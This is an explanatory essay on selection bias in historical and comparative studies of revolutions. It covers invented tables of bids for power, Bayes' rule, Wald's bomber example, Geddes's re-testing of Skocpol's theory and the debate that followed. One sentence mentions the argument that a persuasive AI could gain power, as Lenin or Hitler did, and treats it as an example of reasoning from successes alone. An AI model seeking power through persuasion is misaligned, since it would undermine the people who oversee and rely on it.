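# Selecting on the dependent variable in historical studies of revolutions and movements

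## What does it mean to select on the dependent variable?

Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases for a study because they share the outcome the study tries to explain. For example, someone who wants to know why revolutions happen might look at France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, and offer what the three countries had in common as the explanation. Many political scientists regard this as an error, because countries that had no revolution may have shared the same features. The practice is still common in research on revolutions and political movements, and people do it without noticing.

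The dependent variable is the outcome under study, here whether a revolution occurred. An explanatory condition is a proposed cause of that outcome, such as defeat in war or a gifted orator. A country that had a revolution is a positive case, and a country that did not is a negative case. The population is all the cases to which the explanation should apply, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

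These terms depend on what counts as a revolution. The sociologist Colin Beck compares two influential definitions in *Revolutions Against the State*. Theda Skocpol's "social revolution" is a rapid and basic change in a society's state and class structures, carried through in part by revolt from below. An uprising that the army crushes in a week doesn't change these structures, so a researcher who collects social revolutions leaves out failed attempts like this one. Charles Tilly's "revolutionary situation" begins when two or more blocs make incompatible claims to control the state and each has the loyalty of a significant part of the people. Only some of these situations end in social revolution, so a researcher who collects them gets cases with both outcomes.

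The population also depends on the question. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a guide for students, points out that the two modern world wars are the whole population for a scholar who treats world wars as a class of their own, but only a small sample for one who studies wars between states. The base rate changes with the population. Ten revolutions are 1% of 1,000 attempts, but 0.1% of 10,000 "country-years" (one country in one year).

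### The share that a study finds and the share that an explanation needs

A bid for power is an organised attempt by a person or group outside government to take control of a state. Suppose a historian studies 10 successful bids and finds a gifted orator in 9 of them. This doesn't show that oratory helps bids succeed. If it does help, bids with an orator should succeed more often than bids without one, and the historian can't compare those success rates without also studying bids that failed.

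Ordinary language makes the two easy to confuse. *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, an online chapter for a data analysis course, gives the example that people who live to 100 typically take vitamins. This sounds like evidence that vitamins lengthen life, but it doesn't show how many of the people who died at 70 also took them.

An invented example shows how much can turn on the missing cases. Imagine 1,000 bids for power, of which 10 succeed, so that the base rate is 1%. As before, 9 of the 10 successes had a gifted orator. In version A, most of the failures had one as well:

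| Version A | Gifted orator | No gifted orator | All bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Failed | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Orators are simply common here, and a bid does no better for having one. In version B orators are rare among the failures:

| Version B | Gifted orator | No gifted orator | All bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 9 | 1 | 10 |
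| Failed | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 8.3% | 0.11% | 1% |

Now a bid with an orator is about 74 times as likely to succeed as a bid without one. But the top row is the same in both tables, and a historian who studies only the 10 successes has only that row. More years in the archives of those 10 movements would not help, because the two versions differ only in the row below. This is why the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) wrote in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that a study of successes collects "only half the information needed".

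The top row could look the same even if orators hurt a bid's chances. If 980 of the 990 failures had an orator, then bids with an orator succeeded 9 times in 989 (0.9%), and bids without one succeeded once in 11 (9.1%).

Version B also shows that a condition can greatly raise the chance of success and still leave it low, since 99 of the 108 bids with an orator failed. Some writers infer from Lenin or Hitler that a persuasive AI could gain power. Both men belong in the top row of such a table, with the successes. To estimate how often persuasion of that quality wins power, we also need to count the gifted persuaders in the bottom row, who tried and failed.

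Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two shares. Write S for success, F for failure and O for the presence of an orator, and let P(O | S) stand for the probability that a bid had an orator given that it succeeded. Then:

P(S | O) = P(O | S) × P(S) / P(O)

The study of successes supplies P(O | S), which is 0.9. The base rate, P(S), is 0.01. The remaining term, P(O), is the share of all bids that had an orator, and nobody can work it out without the failures:

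P(O) = P(O | S) × P(S) + P(O | F) × P(F)

In version A this comes to 0.009 + 0.891 = 0.9, and the chance of success with an orator is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.9, or 1%. In version B it comes to 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108, or 8.3%.

The rule is perhaps easier to use with odds. The odds of success for a bid with an orator equal the overall odds multiplied by P(O | S) / P(O | F), which measures how much more common orators are among successes than among failures. The overall odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. In version A the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so having an orator doesn't change the odds. In version B it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 1 to 11. A historian who wants to use the 90% therefore also has to find out how common orators were among the failures and how many failures there were.

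The course chapter makes a related point about correlation, using data from a 1998 campaign in New Haven, Connecticut, that telephoned people to encourage them to vote. Among those who voted, 53.6% had received a call. The correlation between calls and voting is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. In a sample of voters, voting never varies, so its standard deviation and its covariance with calls are both zero. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A study of voters alone therefore gives no estimate, which is different from an estimate of no effect. When the chapter includes the non-voters, turnout is higher among the people who received a call.

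Even that does not settle whether the calls worked because, according to the chapter, the households that received them differed from the others in ways that might also explain their turnout. The same problem applies to version B of the table of bids, where gifted speakers may have joined movements that already had the army behind them, in which case the army's support would explain the success. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon (2004) argues that comparing rates matters because it may help answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether revolution would have been less likely in Russia without the foreign pressures it faced. The bottom row is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

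Reasoning from successes alone has a respectable precedent in the "Method of Agreement", which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). If an effect follows conditions A, B and C on one occasion and A, D and E on another, the method rules out every condition that was not present both times, which leaves A as the cause. Sekhon explains that this is valid only if the effect has a single possible cause, the cause always produces the effect, and the observer measures both without error. None of these assumptions is plausible for revolutions, and Mill himself ridiculed writers who imitated experimental reasoning when they discussed the affairs of nations. The invented bids show how badly the method can go wrong. One of the 10 successes had no orator, so anyone applying the method strictly would rule out oratory as a cause, in version B as well as in version A.

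### Why historians study successes

Scholars choose some revolutions to study partly because they are famous. The political theorist John Dunn justified the choice of revolutions in his 1972 book by writing that no interpretation of modern revolution "could afford to ignore them". Beck (2017), in *The Comparative Method in Practice*, quotes this as an example of selection by historical importance. He examined 148 comparative studies of revolution that social scientists published in English between 1970 and 2009, and found that only 65 gave reasons for their choice of cases. Of these, 15 cited historical importance and 9 cited the use of negative or counterfactual cases.

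The figure of 9 probably understates the interest in failures somewhat. Another common reason, given in 21 studies, was to get variation in the outcome or its proposed causes, and some of those studies will have included failures for that reason. But most authors did not explain their choice at all. Robert Dix, who did, thought it necessary in 1984 to argue that any comparison should include failed attempts, which he noted outnumbered the successful ones.

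Successful movements also leave more records. A movement that captures a state gains control of its archives, schools and printing presses, and its members live to write memoirs, while a conspiracy that the police break up in its first week may leave a single court file or nothing. Failures are therefore harder to study, and convenience affects which cases are chosen. Nine of the studies in Beck's survey cited the availability of data or the author's own interests.

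The wish to explain great events also often leads historians to fix the outcome before they begin their research. Why the Bolsheviks won is a good question, but it gives a historian little reason to look at the people who lost. The Institute of Historical Research's *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr* finds in Carr's fourteen-volume history of Soviet Russia an "extreme lack of interest in failed alternatives to the Bolshevik Revolution". It attributes this to his twenty years in the British Foreign Office, after which he cared almost exclusively about how policy was made, and the defeated alternatives had made none.

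People outside history also select on the dependent variable, and they do it with failures as well as successes. After Mitt Romney lost the 2012 American presidential election, the Republican Party carried out an "autopsy" of the defeat. The course chapter on selection treats this autopsy as a prime example of the mistake. A party that examines only a losing campaign cannot tell which of that campaign's features winning campaigns also had.

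### Survivorship bias

In all these examples, the researcher could in principle have examined the other cases. Survivorship bias arises when some process has already removed the other cases, so researchers can observe only the survivors.

The standard illustration is a story from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and the mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice to the military on what to do. But the core of the story holds up. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald assumed, on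 good evidence, that hits in combat fell uniformly over the planes. Parts with few holes on the returning planes were therefore likely to be the vulnerable ones.

Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, gives a numerical example with much the same structure as the table of bids. Of 400 planes, 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and 8 have three to five. Every damaged plane on the airfield has survived its damage, so a mechanic who looked only at those planes might think that hits were harmless.

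Wald knew that 20 planes were missing, and he filled the gap with two assumptions: enemy fire had downed all 20, and each hit was as dangerous as the last. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any one hit. If 8% of the planes return with one hit, then 0.08/q is the share that would have taken exactly one hit had the bullets been dummies. For two hits the share is 0.05/q², and so on. These shares must add up to the 20% of planes that did not return untouched:

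0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. On these assumptions, about 12 of the 20 lost planes were brought down by the first hit they took. Wald could calculate this because he knew how many planes had set out. Historians of revolution seldom know how many attempts to take power were made, because nobody keeps a register of them.

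Including every case on record does not solve the problem either. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, the political scientists David Waldner and Benjamin Smith argue that data sets covering all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study also affected which countries survived. They describe survivorship bias as "related to but distinct from selection on the dependent variable" and class it as a form of collider bias, a distortion that can arise when a researcher looks only at cases that share a feature (here, survival) and both the proposed cause and something else influence that feature.

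The same thing can happen to failed bids for power. Suppose version B is true, but because orators leave speeches behind, the archives preserve all 99 failures with an orator and only 11 of the 891 without. A historian who counted every recorded failure would find 9 successes in 108 bids with an orator and 1 success in 12 bids without. Both rates are 8.3%, so the historian would conclude that oratory made no difference.

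## What happened when Geddes added the missing cases?

Geddes took well-known studies with cases chosen by outcome, added missing cases, and checked whether the conclusions still held. Her main target was *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Skocpol's explanation begins with a threat from abroad. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries and found that most of their defeats in war had not led to revolution.

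Geddes's test is less conclusive than it seems, because critics have questioned whether Skocpol's theory applies to Latin America, and Geddes's own table, read differently, slightly supports the theory.

### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol's explanation of revolutions started from weak states. *France, Russia, China*, a 1976 article that set out the argument before the book did, borrowed a line from the historian Christopher Lasch: "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". Peasants in the old monarchies nearly always had grievances, so grievances could not explain why a few of these countries had revolutions at particular times.

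The article calls these countries "agrarian bureaucracies", farming societies in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class jointly controlled the peasants. The state needed the landlords' cooperation to collect taxes, and the landlords needed the state's soldiers to collect rents. Skocpol named eight clear examples: France, Russia and China, and also Prussia, Austria, Spain, Japan and Turkey.

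The sequence begins with pressure from abroad. England's commercial and industrial growth forced its European rivals to find more money for their armies and navies, and European expansion later put similar pressure on states elsewhere. Officials responded with reforms, mainly to raise more tax. But they could take only so much from the peasants, so almost any serious reform threatened the landlords' privileges.

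The outcome depended on whether the landlords could block the reforms, and in France they could. The monarchy had sold judicial offices to wealthy men whom it could not dismiss, and their courts, the parlements, obstructed tax reform throughout the eighteenth century. France fought in every general European war during that time and gained nothing from them. By the end of the American War of Independence, the treasury could no longer borrow, and the king's ministers had to propose new taxes again. The parlements resisted and called for a meeting of the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Army officers came from the same privileged groups as the judges and were reluctant to put down the unrest that followed.

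In China the landlords had gained their power more recently. The dynasty had been too weak to put down the Taiping Rebellion in the mid-nineteenth century, so the landed gentry raised armies to defeat it and took over the collection of various taxes. After that the central government could not raise enough money to pay its foreign debts. In 1911 it tried to buy a railway in which local gentry had invested heavily. This set off an uprising, and one province after another declared independence.

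Russia reached the same point by a different route. Most of its senior officials did not live off land, so the tsar could free the serfs in 1861 and start building heavy industry in the 1890s. But years of defeat in the First World War left the army unable to keep order at home. Skocpol argued that Russia could not have stayed out of the war, because it belonged to the European system of states and depended on Western loans. She compared this collapse with 1905, when many of the same groups rebelled with the same grievances. She thought that revolution failed because the war with Japan was small and distant, and the government could bring its troops back once the war ended.

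Besides the collapse of the state, a revolution required peasants who were able to revolt. Skocpol thought that this depended on villages having some solidarity and little daily supervision by landlords. French peasants owned about a third of the land, farmed most of the rest as tenants or sharecroppers, and largely ran their own village affairs. When royal authority failed in 1789, they attacked the landlords' feudal rights and nobody could stop them. China was a partial exception, since the Communists had to mobilise the peasants there.

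In this account, organised revolutionaries could have a great effect only once the state had broken down in a country whose peasants were able to revolt. Skocpol adds in the conclusion of *States and Social Revolutions* that none of the three states broke down because of revolutionaries' efforts. If she is right, Lenin's gifts mattered in 1917 because the tsarist state had already collapsed for other reasons.

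### The failures that Skocpol did include

Skocpol identified what the three revolutions had in common and also examined countries that had no social revolution, so her book is not a no-variance design (a study in which every case has the same outcome).

Two of these negative cases concern the landlords. Prussia around 1800 and Japan in the late nineteenth century faced threats at least as severe as France's, but their landed classes lacked an independent base from which to block reform, and the elite held together. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, she argues that Prussia had no revolution after Napoleon defeated it in 1806 because the king made political, social and military reforms with the partial consent of the ruling classes. Two other cases concern the peasants. In Britain during the Civil War and in Germany in 1848, the elite did split, but peasant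 villages depended too heavily on landlords to take advantage of the split.

Skocpol described this as an application of Mill's methods, including his "Method of Difference", which in its strict form compares two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. France and Prussia differed in many ways, and Sekhon points out that Skocpol was at best using a weaker version, which applies the Method of Agreement twice, first to find what the revolutions shared and then to find what the other cases all lacked. Even this weaker version, applied strictly, would have damaged her theory. It would rule out powerful landlords as a cause of revolution, because Russia's landlords, unlike those in France and China, could not block reform.

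Geddes considered the contrast cases a step in the right direction, though she thought a few hand-picked failures were a weaker test than a larger random sample. Her main objection was that none of them tested the first step of Skocpol's argument, that lost wars, threats of invasion and colonial struggles "directly contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises". Prussia and Japan cannot test this claim because they faced foreign threats too. They show that a threat does not always bring revolution, which Skocpol accepted. To find out whether a threat makes revolution more likely, a researcher needs to compare countries that faced a threat with countries that did not, all with the right kind of landlords and villages.

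Geddes also doubted that France was under much threat. It was arguably the most powerful country in the world at the time, and certainly safer than its neighbours. The sociologist Jack Goldstone, whom Sekhon cites, likewise argued that France was relatively free of foreign threat when its revolution began. If France's situation counts as a threat, a great many countries have faced one, and very few of them had revolutions.

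### Nine countries in Latin America

The ideal test would cover every country since the French Revolution that had powerful landlords and self-governing villages. Identifying them all would require detailed knowledge of the whole world, so Geddes settled for nine countries that she thought fitted the description: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. In each, the dominant class owned land or mines and shared political power. Each also had a large population of indigenous and mixed descent, many of whom lived in self-governing villages with absentee landlords.

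She then needed a measure of threat that would leave no room for argument about whether a country was "really" threatened. She counted only countries that had lost a war and had also lost territory or suffered an invasion, which is a much worse experience than France had before 1789. She allowed 20 years for a defeat to produce a revolution, and she used Skocpol's own definition of revolution. These were the results from independence to 1989:

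| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated within the past 20 years | Bolivia 1952 (defeated 1935) | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
| Not defeated within the past 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All others |

The dates in the top right cell mark the defeats. Geddes listed a few other countries separately. She treated Cuba's 1959 revolution as an intermediate case because it did not involve massive lower-class uprisings. El Salvador, Peru and Guatemala had long peasant insurgencies that were still unresolved when she wrote.

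Only Bolivia in 1952 fits the theory. Geddes acknowledged that the two revolutions without a defeat, in Mexico and Nicaragua, are weak evidence against it, because both countries may have been under foreign pressure short of a lost war. The seven defeats without a revolution are stronger evidence. On her reading, these countries had the landlords and villages that the theory requires and faced a greater threat than France did, yet none had a revolution within 20 years. Geddes concluded that a broader range of cases would have led Skocpol to different conclusions.

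Geddes did not claim that her test definitively refuted Skocpol's argument. She had not chosen the countries at random, so they might share some feature that made the test invalid. Her measure of threat was also cruder than Skocpol's concept, and a better one might have counted Mexico and Nicaragua as threatened. But she argued that any measure loose enough to include Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 would also add dozens of years in which a threatened country had no revolution.

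Another weakness is that experts might dispute whether the villages were independent enough of the landlords. Geddes addressed this only in a footnote, where she wrote that perhaps the best evidence was that several of these countries had had revolutions and most had had sustained peasant revolutionary movements. This is close to circular, because it uses the outcome to establish one of the proposed causes. If landlords did control the villages of Peru in 1883, for example, Skocpol's theory would not predict a revolution there, so the absence of one after Peru's defeat would not count against the theory.

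### Was revolution more likely after a defeat?

The seven defeats disprove the claim that a threat always leads to revolution in a country with the right social structure, but not the claim that a threat makes revolution more likely. Testing the second claim requires comparing the rates of revolution in threatened and unthreatened countries. Sekhon noticed that Geddes never made this comparison, although she had set out to learn whether revolutions are more frequent in threatened countries.

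In Geddes's table, revolution followed 1 of the 8 defeats, so the first rate is 12.5%. The second rate requires a number for the bottom right cell, where she had written only "all others". Sekhon obtained one by dividing the years with neither a defeat nor a revolution into 20-year blocks, to match Geddes's window.

He did this in two ways. The first used only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table: Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. Their 684 quiet years make 34.2 blocks. Adding the two periods that ended in revolution, in Mexico and Nicaragua, gives a rate of 2 / (34.2 + 2), or about 1 in 18. This count is unfavourable to Skocpol because it includes the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua but not those countries' quiet decades. The second way used the 1,337 quiet years of all nine countries, or 66.85 blocks, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 34.

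| | Revolutions | 20-year periods | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a defeat | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| No defeat, quiet years of four countries | 2 | 36.2 | 5.5% |
| No defeat, quiet years of all nine countries | 2 | 68.9 | 2.9% |

Revolution was 2.3 or 4.3 times as frequent after a defeat as at other times, depending on the count. Seven of the eight defeats were not followed by revolution, but this is weak evidence against the theory because revolutions were even rarer at other times.

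Sekhon thought it was not obvious how to test the difference between these rates, but he reported a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the rates. It gave a probability of about 94% that revolution was more likely after a defeat. The estimate treats the observations as independent, which they are not. Peru and Bolivia lost the same two wars, in 1839 and 1883, so the eight defeats come from only six wars.

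A simple check, added here and not taken from Sekhon, is less encouraging. Suppose that defeat makes no difference, and scatter the 3 revolutions at random over 44 periods, of which 8 follow a defeat and 36 do not. The probability that none of the three falls after a defeat is:

(36/44) × (35/43) × (34/42) = 0.54

By chance alone, at least one revolution would therefore follow a defeat about 46% of the time, or 28% of the time with 69 other periods instead of 36. This does not contradict Sekhon's 94%, which is the probability that there is a real difference, given the data and the starting assumption. But a table that would arise this often by chance is only weak evidence of a real difference.

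The result also depends on a single case, Bolivia, where the revolution came 17 years after the country's defeat. If Geddes had allowed 15 years instead of 20, the top row would have contained no revolutions, and the table would have tended to contradict Skocpol's theory. If a broader measure of threat had moved Mexico or Nicaragua into the top row, the table might have supported her theory more strongly, depending on how many periods without a revolution also moved there.

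Even a large and reliable difference would not show that defeats cause revolutions. Sekhon gives the example of weak states, which may both attract foreign attack and be prone to revolution. In that case, the government might have fallen even without the war.

Skocpol may not have wanted this defence. In 1984 she wrote that comparative history looks for causes that combine "necessarily (rather than probably)" to produce an outcome, and Sekhon thought this explained why Geddes and others had read her as they did. The political scientist James Mahoney gave the looser reading some support by pointing out that Skocpol also compared degrees, as when she gave foreign threat a much larger part in Russia's revolution than in France's. Douglas Dion offered a third reading, in which she proposed only necessary conditions, without which revolution never occurs. On that reading, the seven defeats are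 irrelevant and only Mexico and Nicaragua could refute her. Dion disputed how Geddes had classified both.

Sekhon acknowledged that his recalculation does not justify Skocpol's research design. Her book lacked the data needed to compare the two rates. He could compare them only because Geddes had looked for defeats that did not lead to revolution.

### Does the theory cover Latin America?

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, objected to Geddes's choice of cases. Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been under colonial rule, and said it was not a general theory of revolution. None of Geddes's nine countries meets that description, and Skocpol had explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952, two of the three revolutions in the table.

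Skocpol made this restriction because she thought that colonial rule, economic dependence on richer countries, and modern armies that were separate from the landed class had all changed how revolutions came about elsewhere. If she was right, Geddes's result is what she would have expected. Collier and Mahoney draw the general lesson that when added cases lead to a different answer, the original choice of cases may have been biased, but different causes may also have been at work in the new cases. Geddes's table cannot show which explanation is correct.

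This is close to a reply from Skocpol herself, since it rests on what she wrote 11 years before Geddes's paper. Her later essays also deal with the wider world. In *Social Revolutions in the Modern World*, Skocpol (1994) asks why social revolutions have happened in some countries but not in others that seem similar, and which types of regime are vulnerable to revolutionary movements.

The restriction protects the theory, but Collier and Mahoney accept that a critic may challenge the limits an author sets. Their complaint is that Geddes did not do so. Sekhon was more sympathetic to Geddes and agreed that it is unclear why the theory should apply so narrowly. Skocpol's own earlier work gives some reason for suspicion. In her 1976 article, she wrote that the absence of her conditions "constitutes equally well an explanation" of why other societies had no successful social revolution, which is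 a much broader claim than the one Collier and Mahoney defend.

The restriction also leaves few cases. Of the eight agrarian bureaucracies the article names, three had the revolutions Skocpol wanted to explain, and she used Prussia and Japan as contrasts. The other three, Austria, Spain and Turkey, would be obvious candidates for a test that stayed closer to the limits she set. But even if all three fitted the theory, eight cases could not show much about how often foreign threats lead to revolution. A theory that applies only to such states also cannot explain what happened in Bolivia or Nicaragua, even if it is right about France.

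Geddes later widened her test in *Paradigms and Sand Castles* (2003), in a chapter with the same main title as her 1990 paper. According to Panzano's *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, she applied Skocpol's hypotheses to other countries in Europe as well as Latin America, and could not confirm most of the proposed causes. The European cases partly meet the objection about colonial history. Geddes still thought that studies of successes alone were useful for investigating how a cause produces its effect. In 1990, she had called them ideal for working out the details and for suggesting explanations that other research could test.

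### Labour repression and economic growth

Geddes's two other tests in the 1990 paper concern economics, where better figures are available. One deals with Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew very fast in the decades after 1960. All five governments tightly controlled workers, and many scholars concluded that this had helped growth. Some argued that it attracted foreign investment, and others that an economy built on exports needed cheap and disciplined labour.

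Geddes gave each developing country a score for labour repression. A score of 1 meant free unions and fairly frequent strikes, as in India or Jamaica. A score of 4 meant that unions were illegal or under complete government control, that strikes were practically impossible, or that violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria or in Chile after 1973. She left out Communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Then she compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The table gives r-squared, the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line relationship with repression accounts for:

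| Countries compared | r-squared |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| Developing countries in general | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

In East Asia, the more repressive countries grew faster. Across developing countries in general, the more repressive ones grew marginally slower, but the relationship was very weak. Geddes attributed the difference to the choice of region. East Asian countries grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so a scholar who studied only East Asia was in effect choosing countries for their growth. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, because a comparison of only two variables can miss an effect hidden by other factors.

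Collier and Mahoney took this result seriously but doubted that selection bias explained it. Truncation (keeping only cases above or below some value of the outcome) normally weakens a correlation among the remaining cases, but Geddes found a much stronger one among the fast growers. Collier and Mahoney suspected that repression might work differently in different groups of countries.

Collier and Mahoney also questioned Geddes's comparison of more advanced countries. It apparently left out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, three of the seven countries in the East Asian group, and it counted Chile and Argentina as repressive countries that grew slowly. Collier and Mahoney thought that powerful labour movements had first contributed to economic crises in both countries, and that the slow growth was a legacy of those crises. This would support the theory that strong unions hold back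 growth. They tentatively expected a substantial positive correlation between repression and growth once the missing countries were added and Chile and Argentina were reclassified, but they gave no new figure. The missing countries do not affect the comparison of developing countries in general, which had no minimum level of development.

### Inflation in Chile

The remaining test deals with the choice of years rather than countries. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that inflation could substitute for political violence. Rival groups could each win higher wages or prices and feel they had gained something, while inflation cancelled out the gains. In time they would see that competing this way was futile, and inflation would come under control.

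Hirschman's inflation figures for Chile ran from 1930 to 1961. Inflation reached 84% in 1955 and was still 33% in 1959, but it was only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, which looked like the learning he had described. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that this learning had lasted. She thought a conservative president, Jorge Alessandri, was a better explanation for the two calm years. He had won the 1958 election with 31% of the vote and began an all-out effort to stabilise prices in 1959. She argued that an author who picks a case because its latest figures seem to need explaining is selecting on the dependent variable, even if no later figures exist yet.

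Collier and Mahoney checked Geddes's quotation from Hirschman and found that she had cut a sentence in which he allowed for the opposite interpretation, that the groups learn nothing and "nothing is resolved". He had therefore been as cautious as Geddes wanted him to be. They found a similar problem with her use of Raúl Prebisch's 1950 study of world trade, an example in the published version of her article. Prebisch had concluded that exporters of raw materials were getting steadily worse terms of trade, and Geddes attributed this conclusion to the year his data ended. But his last two figures showed an improvement, so they cannot have led him to see a decline.

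Collier and Mahoney still regarded this kind of re-testing as indispensable, and agreed that the later Chilean figures were important. But they denied that an unlucky end point is selection bias, because bias means error in a predictable direction. A study of inflation may make the trend look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it stops in a calm year or a bad one. Across many such studies, the errors need not favor either direction.

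## In which direction are the conclusions distorted?

Choosing cases by their outcome can make a real cause look weaker than it is, an irrelevant trait look like a cause, or two unrelated causes look connected, depending on what the researcher does with the cases. People use "selecting on the dependent variable" for all three errors, and sometimes for other things. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer note in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research* that scholars often mean different things by such terms. They count as one variant a rule that picks the two cases whose outcomes differ most, which is nearly the opposite of studying only successes.

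Geddes noticed that the five fast-growing countries in her labour repression example could mislead researchers in opposite directions. Scholars who compared them without statistics saw that all five repressed labour, and concluded that repression causes growth. A careless statistician would have asked whether the more repressive of the five grew faster, found that they did not, and concluded that repression contributes nothing. In her view, the five countries provide too little information to support either conclusion.

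### When a real cause looks too weak

The statistician's mistake comes from truncation. Collier and Mahoney explain it with an invented set of regional governments. The explanatory condition is "civicness", the political scientist Robert Putnam's term for the strength of a region's civic life, and the outcome is how well the government performs. Both scores run up to about 200. Across all the governments, the line that fits best is:

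performance = 15.5 + 0.77 × civicness

Keeping only the governments that score 120 or more on performance lowers the slope of performance on civicness from 0.77 to 0.18. For two governments 80 points apart in civicness, the predicted gap in performance shrinks from about 62 points to about 14.

The slope falls because governments with low civicness need more help from other factors to pass the cut. At a civicness of 140, the full line predicts a performance of 123, so a government can pass with no other advantages. At a civicness of 60, it predicts only 62, so a government passes only if other factors, such as a rich economy, add at least 58 points. Low-civicness governments without such advantages drop out of the sample, and the advantages of those that remain hide much of what civicness contributes to performance.

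The same point can be put in symbols. Let x be civicness, let a and b be the intercept and slope of the full line, and let e be the combined effect of everything else, which averages zero at every level of x. After the cut, the average performance at a given x is:

a + bx + E(e | e ≥ 120 − a − bx)

The last term is the average of e among the governments that pass. It shrinks as x rises, because a government with more civicness can reach 120 with a smaller e. A line fitted to the remaining cases combines the true slope, b, with this decline, so it is too flat. A study of only the worst performers has the same problem.

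Selecting on the explanatory condition doesn't distort the slope in this way. If a researcher keeps only the governments with a civicness of 120 or more, performance at each remaining level can still be high or low, e still averages zero, and the expected slope is still 0.77. The estimate is less precise because there are fewer cases. The expected slope stays the same on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. If civicness mattered a great deal up to 100 and very little after that, a slope estimated from the most civic governments would be accurate only for them.

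Collier and Mahoney therefore suggest that researchers who want cases with high outcomes can select on a suspected strong cause rather than on the outcome, as long as they include that cause in the analysis and the outcome did not help bring it about. For example, someone interested in revolutions could study countries that had lost wars, whether or not a revolution followed.

Truncation can affect historians' conclusions even though they rarely fit lines to data. Seawright recalls that in 2004 he, Collier and Mahoney described many comparisons between cases as "intuitive regression", a weaker equivalent of statistical analysis. A historian who compares two cases notices whether a large difference in the proposed cause goes with a large difference in the outcome. Among the high performers, outcomes differ less, so the cause tends to seem less important. This is a tendency across many comparisons,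 and any single pair may still give the right answer.

Even a historian who cares only about successes has a reason to look at failures. In the invented data, governments A and B are near the bottom and top of the high performers, and B has much more civicness. Civicness explains little of the gap between them if we look only at the high performers. But both governments are the same distance above the line fitted to all the cases, so by that line civicness explains almost the whole gap. This conclusion depends on civicness having the same effect in good and bad governments, which a specialist might doubt.

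Truncation in this sense requires an outcome that varies by degree, such as votes or years in power. A researcher who compared only parties that won at least 30% of the vote would probably underestimate the effect of whatever attracted voters. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba suggested that such an estimate can serve, on average, as a lower bound on the true effect. But Collier and Mahoney note that when an analysis includes several causes, the bias is often but not always downward. The estimate can also be too high if the cause has a stronger effect in the selected cases than elsewhere.

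### When a shared trait looks like a cause

In a no-variance design every case has the same outcome, so the researcher cannot fit even a misleading regression line. Researchers usually list the traits the cases share and treat them as causes, which overstates the influence of traits that are simply widespread.

Suppose some trait is present in 80% of successful bids for power and 80% of failed ones. The chance that three successful bids all have it is 0.8³, or 51%. A historian who considers 20 such traits should expect to find about 10 of them in all three successes, even though none affects the outcome. With ten successes, the expected number falls to about 2. Adding successes rules out many irrelevant traits, but not those that every bid has, such as followers who dislike the government.

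King, Keohane and Verba advised against these designs in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" from cases with a single outcome, and they thought the problem was so obvious that it hardly needed mentioning.

Collier and Mahoney objected that this is a different problem from selection bias. In econometrics, where the idea was developed, selection bias distorts an estimate of how a cause and an outcome vary together, and a no-variance study makes no such estimate. They also pointed out that the no-variance problem, unlike truncation, is the same whether the cause or the outcome doesn't vary. A historian who studied only gifted orators would learn how often they won power, but not whether other leaders won just as often. The historian might also mistake anything the orators later had in common for a result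 of their oratory.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "selection bias". If the term covers any systematic error that comes from the choice of cases, then it includes treating shared traits as causes, which tends to add false causes. Both sides accept that a study without variation in the outcome cannot test a cause by comparing successes with failures.

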